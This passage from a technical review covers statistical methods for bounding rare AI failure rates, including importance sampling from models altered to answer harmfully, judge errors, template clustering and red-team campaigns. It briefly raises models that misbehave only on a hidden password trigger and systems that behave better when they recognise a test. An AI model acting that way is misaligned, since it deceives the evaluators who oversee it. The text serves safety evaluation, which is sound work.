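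The correction can make the limit worse when the posterior is skewed. After a test without failures, the fitted mean of the log rate is $\ln(a/n)-1/(2a)$. The corrected variance is the derivative of this mean with respect to $a$, which is $1/a+1/(2a^2)$, or 1.5 for the flat prior, where $a=1$. This is much closer to the exact variance of 1.64 than the fitted variance of 1 is. But a normal curve with the corrected variance has a 95% limit of $4.5/n$, compared with $3.1/n$ before the correction and $3.0/n$ for the exact posterior. As with forward KL, the added variance comes from the harmless rates near zero.

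The correction also cannot find a peak that the fit missed, because a small change leaves the fit near the peak it already found. Yao and colleagues object that the correction assumes the fitted means are unbiased, which an analyst cannot test on the real data. But they suggest that their simulation check could partly justify this assumption.

### Richer families

Another option is to fit a more flexible distribution from the start. Copulas describe the dependence between parameters separately from each parameter's own distribution. Griesbauer and colleagues tested a stepwise copula method on a regression whose predictors had correlations of up to 0.9. The factorized fit and a simpler copula method both understated the variances and correlations, while the stepwise fit closely matched MCMC. When the coefficients were independent, the stepwise method stopped without adding any dependence.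 In a larger problem with 50 unknowns, it did not stop until the 46th stage, although the first stage gave nearly all of the improvement. Copulas can correct the correlations, but they leave the tail of each parameter's distribution wrong if that distribution is still normal.

Boosting builds a mixture of normal distributions one component at a time, and the mixture can capture skew and several peaks. Gunawan, Nott and Kohn (2025), in *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models*, applied it to a logistic regression of medication data on 500 people over seven years. The model has an effect for each person, like the effects for harm categories in a pooled model. To make the problem hard, they gave these effects either a two-peaked prior or a heavy-tailed one. The best mixture had 20 components for the two-peaked prior and 14 for the heavy-tailed one, but most of the improvement came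 from the first ten and the first four, respectively. Each component took 5,000 optimization steps.

Gunawan and colleagues decide which effects need improvement by comparing $p$ and $q$ on a grid of values from −5 to 5. This is useful because a grid can reveal a peak where $q$ has no draws. The comparison works because each person's effect depends on only one set of observations once the shared parameters are fixed.

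If fits from different starting points settle on different peaks, an analyst can also combine them directly. When the peaks are well separated and each fit matches its own peak, the reverse-KL objective at each solution equals a common constant plus the logarithm of that peak's probability. In the hidden-fault example, the two objectives would differ by $\ln 9\approx2.2$, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The resulting mixture is the exact posterior, with its limit of one failure in 1,000 trials.

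Normalizing flows are the most flexible choice and the hardest to inspect. In experiments by Griesbauer and colleagues, a flow did well on the correlated regression but introduced a slight correlation between independent coefficients. Flows fitted with reverse KL can still miss peaks, so they need the same checks as simpler families.

### Fitting for the decision

In *Approximate Inference for the Loss-Calibrated Bayesian*, Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) argue that an approximation should be accurate where errors would change the decision. Their method fits the approximation by optimizing an objective that includes the gains and losses from each possible action.

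In the hidden-fault example, suppose that releasing a faulty system costs 100 times as much as delaying a sound one. Multiplying each peak's probability by the cost of a wrong decision there gives 0.9 for the sound system and 10 for the faulty one, so the faulty system's peak has 92% of the weighted total. A mode-seeking fit to this weighted distribution would center on the faulty system's peak, and the evaluator would rightly delay the release.

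Such a fit no longer describes how probable each failure rate is, so its 95% point is not an upper limit in the usual sense. Someone with a different view of the costs would also need a different fit. The method suits a developer with one well-defined decision, but not a report whose readers will make their own decisions.

### What exact methods cost

MCMC and numerical integration on a grid remove the approximation instead of correcting it, but MCMC can be slow enough to make variational inference look attractive. Yao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to leukemia data with 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients, using a prior under which most of the measurements were probably irrelevant. The variational fit took a few minutes and MCMC took hours.

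The variational fit had a k-hat of 9.8. For one of the measurements, it missed a second peak in the parameter that controls how large the coefficient can be. As a result, its distribution for the coefficient was a narrow spike at zero, while the MCMC distribution has two peaks. An analyst relying on this fit would have dismissed a measurement that may well have mattered. The joint k-hat did reflect the missed peak in this case, as Yao and colleagues say it typically does in practice when a fit misses a peak in a single parameter.

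A pooled model of twenty harm categories is far smaller than this, and the analyst can usually fit it with a grid or MCMC in seconds or minutes. The analyst can check a grid result by doubling the number of grid points.

MCMC can also fail. In the hierarchical example of Säilynoja and colleagues, the MCMC fits gave a biased spread, though the software's standard warnings also appeared. In their model of lynx and hares, some chains got stuck on a minor peak until the researchers started them from a quick variational fit. This is a good use for an approximation, because the final limit doesn't depend on the approximation's width.

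### When to abandon the approximation

An evaluator should use a grid or MCMC whenever it can finish before the decision is due. Avoiding a delay of hours rarely justifies accepting an unknown error in the limit for a severe harm. If both are too slow, the approximation has to pass the following checks in order.

Fits from widely scattered starting points should give the same limit. If they don't, the evaluator should combine the peaks into a mixture and continue with that. The k-hat of the result should be below 0.7. If it is higher, the evaluator can run the optimizer for longer, change the parameters or use a family with heavier tails. If none of these helps, the evaluator should give up on the approximation.

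The limit should then come from the reweighted draws, with at least 100 of them above it. With fewer, the random error in the tail probability would be 10% or more. If the model will be used repeatedly or the harm is severe, the evaluator should also simulate 1,000 data sets with about as few failures as the real test. If the true rate exceeds the 99% limit in more than 16 of them, which is two standard errors above the expected 10, the limit is too low.

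If the approximation fails and MCMC is still too slow, the evaluator can use a simpler model with an exact answer. For a category without failures, this can be the separate 95% limit of $3/n$, which may be several times higher than the pooled limit but doesn't require approximating the posterior.

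## Estimating the failure probability by sampling from likely failures

With the simple limit of $3/n$, showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. An evaluator who can read the model's output probabilities can use fewer trials by drawing outputs from another distribution $q$, under which failures are common, and correcting for the difference with importance weights. Choosing $q$ is again a variational problem, and a $q$ that concentrates on some failures and misses others again gives too low an estimate.

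### The failure probability as a normalizing constant

For a fixed prompt, let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model produces the output $y$, and let $F$ be the set of outputs that count as failures. The failure rate for that prompt is

$$\theta=\sum_{y\in F} g(y).$$

The evaluator draws $N$ outputs from $q$, then gives each failure the weight $w=g(y)/q(y)$ and every other output the weight zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of $\theta$ if $q$ can produce every failure the model can.

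The best $q$ is the model's output distribution restricted to failures, $p(y)=g(y)/\theta$ for $y$ in $F$. Every weight then equals $\theta$, so a single draw gives $\theta$ exactly. This $p$ has the same form as a Bayesian posterior, with $g$ as the prior and a likelihood of 1 for failures and 0 for everything else. Its normalizing constant is $\theta$, the quantity the evaluator wants, but MCMC and variational inference are designed to avoid computing that constant.

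Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of the estimate into two parts. If a fraction $r$ of the draws from $q$ are failures, and $q_F$ is the distribution of those failures, then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\theta^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2(p\,\|\,q_F)}{r}\right].$$

The first part shrinks as failures become more common under $q$. The second contains the chi-square divergence, which is the mass-covering divergence with $\alpha=2$ up to a constant factor. This divergence is zero when $q$ produces the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the model does.

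Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000. With 500 direct samples from the model, the standard error is 4.5 times the rate. Using 500 draws from a $q$ that fails 30% of the time and has a chi-square divergence of 9 reduces the standard error to 25% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 155,000 draws to match that.

### A lower and an upper bound

Suppose first that $q$ produces only failures. Every weight then equals $\theta\,p(y)/q(y)$, and averaging its logarithm gives

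$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln w]=\ln\theta-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Reverse KL cannot be negative, so the average on the left is a lower bound on $\ln\theta$, the same bound that standard variational inference maximizes.

For $\alpha$ above 1, the Rényi bound gives an upper bound instead:

$$\frac1\alpha\ln\mathbb{E}_q[w^\alpha]=\ln\theta+\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_{y\in F}p(y)^\alpha q(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the sum on the right is at least 1, so its logarithm cannot be negative. At $\alpha=2$, the upper bound on $\theta$ is the square root of the average squared weight. With a chi-square divergence of 9, this bound is 3.2 times the true rate.

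If $q$ also produces harmless outputs, their weights are zero, and the lower bound is useless because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. To fix this, the evaluator can discard those outputs and multiply the remaining weights by $r$. The upper bound holds with or without this step.

### A route that q never produces

The evaluator has to estimate both bounds from draws of $q$, so the estimates may not bracket the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is $10^{-4}$ and the model can fail by two routes. The first route accounts for a tenth of the failures, and half of the draws from $q$ are failures of this kind, sampled in proportion to their true probabilities. The second route accounts for the other nine tenths, and $q$ never produces it.

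Every failure in the sample then has a weight of $2\times10^{-5}$. After 1,000 draws the estimate is about $10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 3%, so the 95% interval is roughly $0.94\times10^{-5}$ to $1.06\times10^{-5}$. More draws narrow the interval around the same wrong value. The lower bound is also $10^{-5}$, which is valid but only a tenth of the true probability.

The upper bound estimated from all the draws at $\alpha=2$ is $1.4\times10^{-5}$, a seventh of the true rate, so it fails as a bound. Raising $\alpha$ hardly helps, because this kind of average cannot exceed the largest weight in the sample, $2\times10^{-5}$. The true bound is infinite, because the sum in the formula includes failures to which $q$ gives no probability, but the draws contain no sign of this. As with the hidden fault, Pareto k-hat would not indicate a problem.

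Mixing in draws from the original model makes the estimate unbiased again, but not reliable. Suppose a tenth of the 1,000 draws come from the original model. The chance that at least one of these 100 draws fails by the missing route is 0.9%. In the other 99.1% of runs, the estimate stays near $10^{-5}$, which is ten times too low. When such a failure does appear, it gets a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about $10^{-2}$, which is a hundred times too high.

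This kind of estimate can still show that a system is unsafe. Its average over repeated runs is never above $\theta$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20\,\theta$ in at most 5% of runs. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower limit, regardless of which failures $q$ misses. No similar rule gives an upper limit. The evaluator would need about 33,000 direct trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the missing route at least once.

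### Sampling from altered models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this approach on real safety failures. For each of 313 harmful requests, they first sampled 10,000 responses from each of five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

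To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they altered a copy of each model so that it answers harmfully more often, and blended it with the original. They chose the blend by minimizing the forward KL divergence from $p$, which they estimated by reweighting the failures in a pilot sample. This estimate can only reflect routes to failure that appeared in the pilot sample.

Error was measured as the average log ratio between each estimate and the direct estimate from 10,000 samples. By this measure, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. Altering the model more strongly produced more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the original model, which made the estimates more variable. On questions designed to invite flattery or invented facts, importance sampling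 was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where failures were rarest.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. At a rate of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose direct samples contained no failures, so the remaining reference values for requests with that true rate average $1.6\times10^{-4}$. The check is much more informative at rates of $10^{-3}$ and above.

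Some of the estimates are far too low to check. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was $5\times10^{-12}$, while a paraphrase of the same request had an estimate of $1.5\times10^{-3}$. The first estimate means that the original model is very unlikely to write the harmful answers that the altered model wrote, but it may also write other harmful answers that the estimate doesn't count. The high estimates are better supported, because direct sampling from the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

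### Missed routes in practice

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* provides the clearest evidence that missed routes occur in practice. It studies security flaws in code written by versions of Qwen3-8B. ALE makes the flaws common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model. It then labels one batch of 1,024 outputs generated at a well-chosen strength of reversal and derives two estimates from that batch.

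One estimate reweights the failures in the usual way. The other extrapolates, on the assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with the strength of the reversal. Usually this would take labelled batches at several strengths, but the slope at one strength equals an average over the failures found there,

$$\frac{d\ln\theta(s)}{ds}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \ln g_s(y)}{\partial s}\;\Big|\;y\in F\right],$$

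where $g_s$ is the output distribution at strength $s$. The software can compute each term from token probabilities that it already has.

The paper compares both estimates with direct counts of at least five failures for each of 41 targets. The extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three for 37 of them. For the 12 targets that were whole functions, the paper also reports coverage, the share of the directly observed failures whose program also appeared in the altered model's batch. These five targets show how much coverage matters, with each estimate given as a multiple of the direct count:

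| Coverage | Extrapolated | Reweighted | 95% interval for reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.008–0.02 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.19–52 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.021–0.091 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 0.85–2.11 |
| 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.58–1.91 |

The first row shows the same problem as the two-route example, but in real data. The reweighted estimate is nearly 80 times too low, and its narrow interval does not reflect that error. In the second row, one rare failure with a huge weight dominates the estimate and makes it too high, as in the mixture example.

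Extrapolation did better where coverage was poor, but it is sensitive to errors in the slope. Between a failure rate of 12% and one of 1 in 100,000, the natural logarithm falls by 9.4, so a 10% error in the slope changes the answer by a factor of 2.6. The extrapolated estimate was also five times too high for one target with 90% coverage. An evaluator could not use coverage to choose between the two estimates, because measuring it requires the direct counts that the method is meant to replace. But both estimates come from the same batch, so an evaluator can compare them, and a large gap is a useful warning.

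### Training q to cover more routes

Yang and colleagues train $q$ instead of choosing it from a few altered models. They repeatedly adjust a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The variance formula is a reason to use the chi-square divergence as the penalty. But in a small example where $q$ gave little probability to half of the event, most batches contained no draws from that half, and the estimated chi-square divergence was far below its true value. Estimates of reverse KL were close to its true value.

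They therefore use reverse KL and adjust its strength during training to keep the weights even. In one comparison, it gave much more even weights than a chi-square penalty. Dhaka and colleagues also recommend reverse KL for posteriors with many unknowns. But reverse KL cannot recover a missed route, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Whether $q$ finds every route depends mainly on the training signal that determines what $q$ makes more likely.

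They mostly studied harmless events whose probabilities they could measure accurately, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. Every ordinary run of the model gives the probability of that word at each step, even if the word never appears. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million runs were enough to measure a probability of $10^{-9}$ to within about 1%.

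They repeated each estimate many times and recorded the 95th percentile of its error in powers of ten, counting an estimate of zero as an infinite error. For 60 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ on the small model GPT-2, this error averaged 1.17, a factor of 15, with 128 draws per estimate. For events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token outputs, the method needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed 92 million. The method used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling, including training.

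Relative squared error, the usual error measure, favours estimates that are too low. An estimate of a tenth of the true rate has an error of 0.81, while an estimate of ten times the true rate has an error of 81. For one word with a probability near $10^{-10}$, the estimates were the worst of all and mostly too low, yet they appeared to improve the most over direct sampling when measured by squared error.

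The gains were smaller for events that could happen in more ways. When three words had to appear in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but at most 196 times fewer when any order counted. With training included, the largest gains were 35-fold for the fixed order and 11-fold for any order. Yang and colleagues also applied a $q$ trained for one word to a broader event that other words could satisfy. The error grew, as it would for an evaluator whose training signal describes only some of the ways a system can fail.

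MCMC can miss routes to failure too. Yang and colleagues tested the sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which changes outputs step by step towards a chosen rare event. It gave a good estimate for an event with probability $6\times10^{-4}$, but found no examples of three events with probabilities between $1.8\times10^{-6}$ and $1.4\times10^{-8}$, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. Yang and colleagues warn that the sampler's chains can pass the standard convergence check without reaching the event.

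### Sampling only from the original model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of choosing a $q$. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the partial responses that look likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial responses look likely to fail. The method replaces those 2 with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It also thins out the other 98 to 50 that share a weight of 0.98. If 10 of the 50 copies eventually fail and none of the other responses do, the estimate is $10\times0.0004=0.004$.

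Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the method groups the partial responses. The grouping affects only the variance, but a high enough variance can make the method useless. They tested it on a small story-writing model that produces a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With random groups, 91% of runs with 14,336 samples gave an estimate of zero. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would give zero 84% of the time.

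Grouping by the model's internal activations early on, and by a toxicity score later, worked much better. The average over 40 runs was $1.25\times10^{-5}$, within 1% of the reference value of $1.24\times10^{-5}$. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the runs had a standard deviation of $2.07\times10^{-5}$, which gives the average a standard error of 26%, and the reference value comes from only about 13 failures in a million direct samples. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

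Liu and colleagues tested their method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, comparing five runs of 1,024 samples each against a reference estimate from 10,000 direct samples. Their average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26% in three categories, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the failures were not very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. The spread between runs was 20%, 20% and 27% of the reference, while direct sampling with 1,024 samples would have a spread of 19%, 16% and 62%. The method therefore had a smaller spread than direct sampling only in the category with the rarest failures.

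A stronger argument for the method is that its samples remain valid if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counts as a failure, which raised the reference rate from $4.4\times10^{-5}$ to $2.9\times10^{-4}$. Two methods that had concentrated on the original failures gave estimates within 8% of the old rate but about 60% below the new one. All but one of the weighted-ensemble versions gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate, and the exception was 14% too high. An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to broaden should prefer samples from the original model, or choose $q$ again each time the definition changes.

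### Estimating from a model's internals

All of these methods need to find at least one failure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, argues that this may be impossible for the failures that matter most. A model might misbehave only on an input that no search can find, such as one containing a secret password. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) therefore also tried to estimate a failure's probability from the distribution of the model's internal activations, without finding an input that causes the failure.

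Suppose a failure requires two internal signals to be high at once, and each is high on one input in 1,000. If the signals are independent, the probability of the failure is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs will then contain about ten with each signal high, but probably none with both high. Wu and Hilton's method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs provide 100 million combinations. Like a factorized approximation, it gives inaccurate estimates when the parts depend on each other.

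Wu and Hilton found that searching for inputs gave better estimates overall than using activations, and that both beat direct sampling. However, they adjusted every method's output using the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment on models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the most likely next one, for tokens where this probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no such inputs and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method never gave zero, but its estimates tended to be too high.

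Parulekar and Liu propose another method based on activations, a form of adaptive multilevel splitting. It starts with a population of random activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies the survivors to restore the population, moves the copies around by MCMC without letting them fall below that round's cutoff, and repeats. If half survive each round, 20 rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a million.

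The method draws its activations from a fitted distribution, so its estimates depend on the tail of that distribution. In tuning, normal distributions gave a median error score about five times higher than Student-t distributions did. Even with Student-t distributions, some estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a mismatch between the fitted and actual tails. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because a token with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

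The best method depends on how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. The score Wu and Hilton used penalizes an estimate ten times too low 4.8 times as much as one ten times too high, and it gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu keep the penalty for zero finite and let the user set the balance between underestimates and overestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, recombination was best because it tends to overestimate.

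Parulekar and Liu designed the score so that the true probability always gets the best result, but it does not reward a cautious upper limit from an uncertain evaluator. After $n$ trials without failures and with a flat prior, the report with the lowest expected penalty is about $1/n$ if underestimates are penalized more and about $0.5/n$ if the penalties are balanced, while the 95% upper limit is $3/n$. A good score is therefore evidence that a method's estimates are accurate on average, but not that its upper limits are safe.

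The Alignment Research Center has since gone further in avoiding samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Parulekar and Liu explain that this can be more efficient than sampling even for rare events, but the results are for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Nobody has yet shown that it works for a trained language model.

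### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An evaluator may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among millions of future prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the failure probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest ones. They assume that the score $-\ln(-\ln\theta)$ has an exponential upper tail across prompts, which is equivalent to

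$$P(\theta>x)\approx C\,(-\ln x)^a$$

for large $x$, with $C$ and $a$ estimated from the riskiest test prompts. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same factor. If the highest probability is typically $10^{-8}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-6}$ among 1,000, that factor is 0.75, and the forecasts are:

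| Prompts | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. To save computing, they sometimes used the probability of one fixed harmful answer in place of the total probability of harm, which leaves out all other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead based the forecast on importance-sampling estimates of the total. They fitted it to 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Their result shows that the forecast extends to new wordings of the same requests, but it doesn't test new kinds of request.

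The forecast also depends on the riskiest test prompts being typical of the even riskier ones still to come. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, and the table's forecast of the highest failure probability among 100,000 prompts would then be one in 2,400. But there is a 63% chance that those 100,000 prompts include at least one with the trigger, which would make the highest failure probability one in two.

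## Intervals made too narrow by the data and the model

Even an exact posterior can give an upper limit that is too low if the likelihood makes false assumptions. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each of 250 answers ten times, and used MCMC to estimate how often each judge accepted a wrong answer. Nearly all the MCMC runs converged, yet the 95% intervals contained the rate computed from human labels in none of 42 settings. The statistical model treated the ten judgments of an answer as independent, but a judge that got an answer wrong once tended to get it wrong again. On the easier, balanced half of the benchmark, ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Allowing for this correlation raised the intervals' coverage on that half to 90%.

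The limit of $3/n$ after a test with no observed failures depends on similar assumptions, namely that the trials are independent, the judge is perfect and the test prompts resemble real use.

### Prompts from the same template

Testers often write a few dozen templates and generate many prompts from each. A system that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the others, so 25 such prompts tell the evaluator less than 25 unrelated ones. If each template has $m$ prompts and the outcomes within a template have correlation $c$, the standard correction for the effective number of prompts is

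$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,c}.$$

With $m=25$ and $c=0.1$, the denominator is 3.4 and the effective sample is $0.29n$.

Measured correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 responses to each prompt, so its 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore gives as much information as about 130 independent questions, and accounting for this widens the error bar on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Neither study measured rare harms, whose correlation could be different.

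Kaur warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the formula for an exact upper limit and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the two formulas this requires:

$$c=\frac{1}{a+b+1},\qquad P(\text{no failures in } m \text{ prompts})=\frac{B(a,\,b+m)}{B(a,b)},$$

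where $B$ is the beta function. When the mean failure rate $\mu=a/(a+b)$ is small, the second formula is close to $e^{-h\mu}$, with

$$h=\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{a+b}{a+b+i}.$$

A clean template with $m$ prompts therefore counts as $h$ independent prompts. For $m=25$ and $c=0.1$, $h$ is 12.3, so the effective sample is $0.49n$ rather than $0.29n$. For 1,000 clean prompts from 40 templates and a flat prior on the mean rate, the 95% upper limits, in failures per 1,000 prompts, are:

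| Correlation within a template | Using $n_{\text{eff}}$ | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 12 |
| 1 | 71 | 71 |

The simple correction is too pessimistic here because it describes the variance of the failure count, and much of that variance comes from the few templates that fail many times. But the chance of a test with no failures depends only on whether any template fails.

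A test with no failures cannot show how strongly failures cluster, because measuring clustering requires at least two failures. The evaluator can estimate $c$ from an older system that failed more often, or report the limit for several values of $c$. A larger model can account for clustering with a random effect for each template, though a variational fit may understate the spread of these effects. *Who Gets Named* used variational Bayes to fit a model with an effect for each prompt, and checked the standard errors with a second method that doesn't use a posterior.

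Sampling several responses to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is what users experience.

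### Mistakes by the judge

A test with thousands of responses usually needs an automated judge. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. The probability that it flags a random output is

$$\phi=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of a million outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless outputs, so about 8% of the flags are real.

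The classical correction solves this equation for $\theta$, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models. With $k$ flags in $n$ outputs, the estimate is $(k/n-f)/(s-f)$. This is negative when there are fewer flags than the expected number of false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative estimates to zero. For the judge above and 10,000 outputs, the corrected estimate would be zero or negative 47% of the time, even though the system does fail.

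Putting both error rates in the likelihood avoids this. If people have labelled $N_1$ real failures and $N_0$ harmless outputs, and the judge flagged $x_1$ and $x_0$ of them, the model is

$$k\sim\text{Binomial}(n,\phi),\quad x_1\sim\text{Binomial}(N_1,s),\quad x_0\sim\text{Binomial}(N_0,f).$$

This has only three unknowns, so a grid can compute the posterior. Suppose the judge flags 10 of 10,000 outputs. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the 95% upper limits are:

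| What the evaluator knows | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Treats every flag as a failure and assumes no misses | 17 |
| $s=90\%$, $f=0.1\%$ exactly | 9 |
| $s=90\%$, judge flagged 1 of 1,000 harmless outputs | 13 |
| $s=90\%$, a person checked the flags and found 1 real | 5.3 |

Checking ten flags by hand takes far less work than labelling 1,000 harmless outputs, and the limit it gives is lower. For very rare failures, it is impractical to learn the false-alarm rate accurately enough. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, getting the standard error down to that size would take about 124,000 labelled harmless outputs, even with unlimited test outputs, according to the variance formula of Lee and colleagues.

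In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting for the judge's errors reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. When the posterior included the uncertainty about those errors, the interval for the difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

Misses are harder to correct for because nobody sees them. If the judge flags nothing, the limit doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate and equals $3/(sn)$. At 90% sensitivity, that is $3.3/n$. If the evaluator knows only that the judge caught 9 of 10 known failures, and puts a flat prior on the sensitivity, the limit is $3.8/n$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions and found that its reported rates could be three to six times too low. The judge flagged nothing on one data set, and the paper concludes that nobody can bound the true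 rate from such a result without independent human labels. With labels that establish a sensitivity of 20%, the limit would be $15/n$. Even this limit fails if the misses aren't random, since a judge that catches 90% of failures overall may never catch a particular kind.

### Test prompts and real prompts

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, this result places no limit on the failure rate in use. The system could fail on every prompt of a kind that the test rarely includes but users send all the time.

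One possible assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than $R$ times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most $R$ times the rate in the test, so the limit becomes $3R/n$. If a share $w$ of real prompts is of kinds that the test leaves out entirely, the system might fail on all of them, and the limit becomes roughly

$$w+\frac{3R}{n}.$$

With $w=1\%$, no amount of testing can bring this below one in 100. To go lower, the evaluator has to assume something about the untested prompts, for example that their failure rates come from the same population as those of the tested prompts.

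Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the queries came from ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

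### An adaptive attack is one trial

Human red-teamers change their approach after every refusal, so their prompts are not independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

Suppose five such campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail to produce harm. With a flat prior, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a campaign produces harm is 39%. An evaluator who treated the 500 prompts as independent would report an upper limit of 0.6% per prompt.

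A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they would nearly always succeed against an unsafe system. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In Kaur's illustration, $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5, so a high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough to make a failed campaign reassuring.

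Measuring $q_1$ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed. Even a measured $q_1$ would be too high for a system that behaves better when it recognises a test.

### What eight test suites can show

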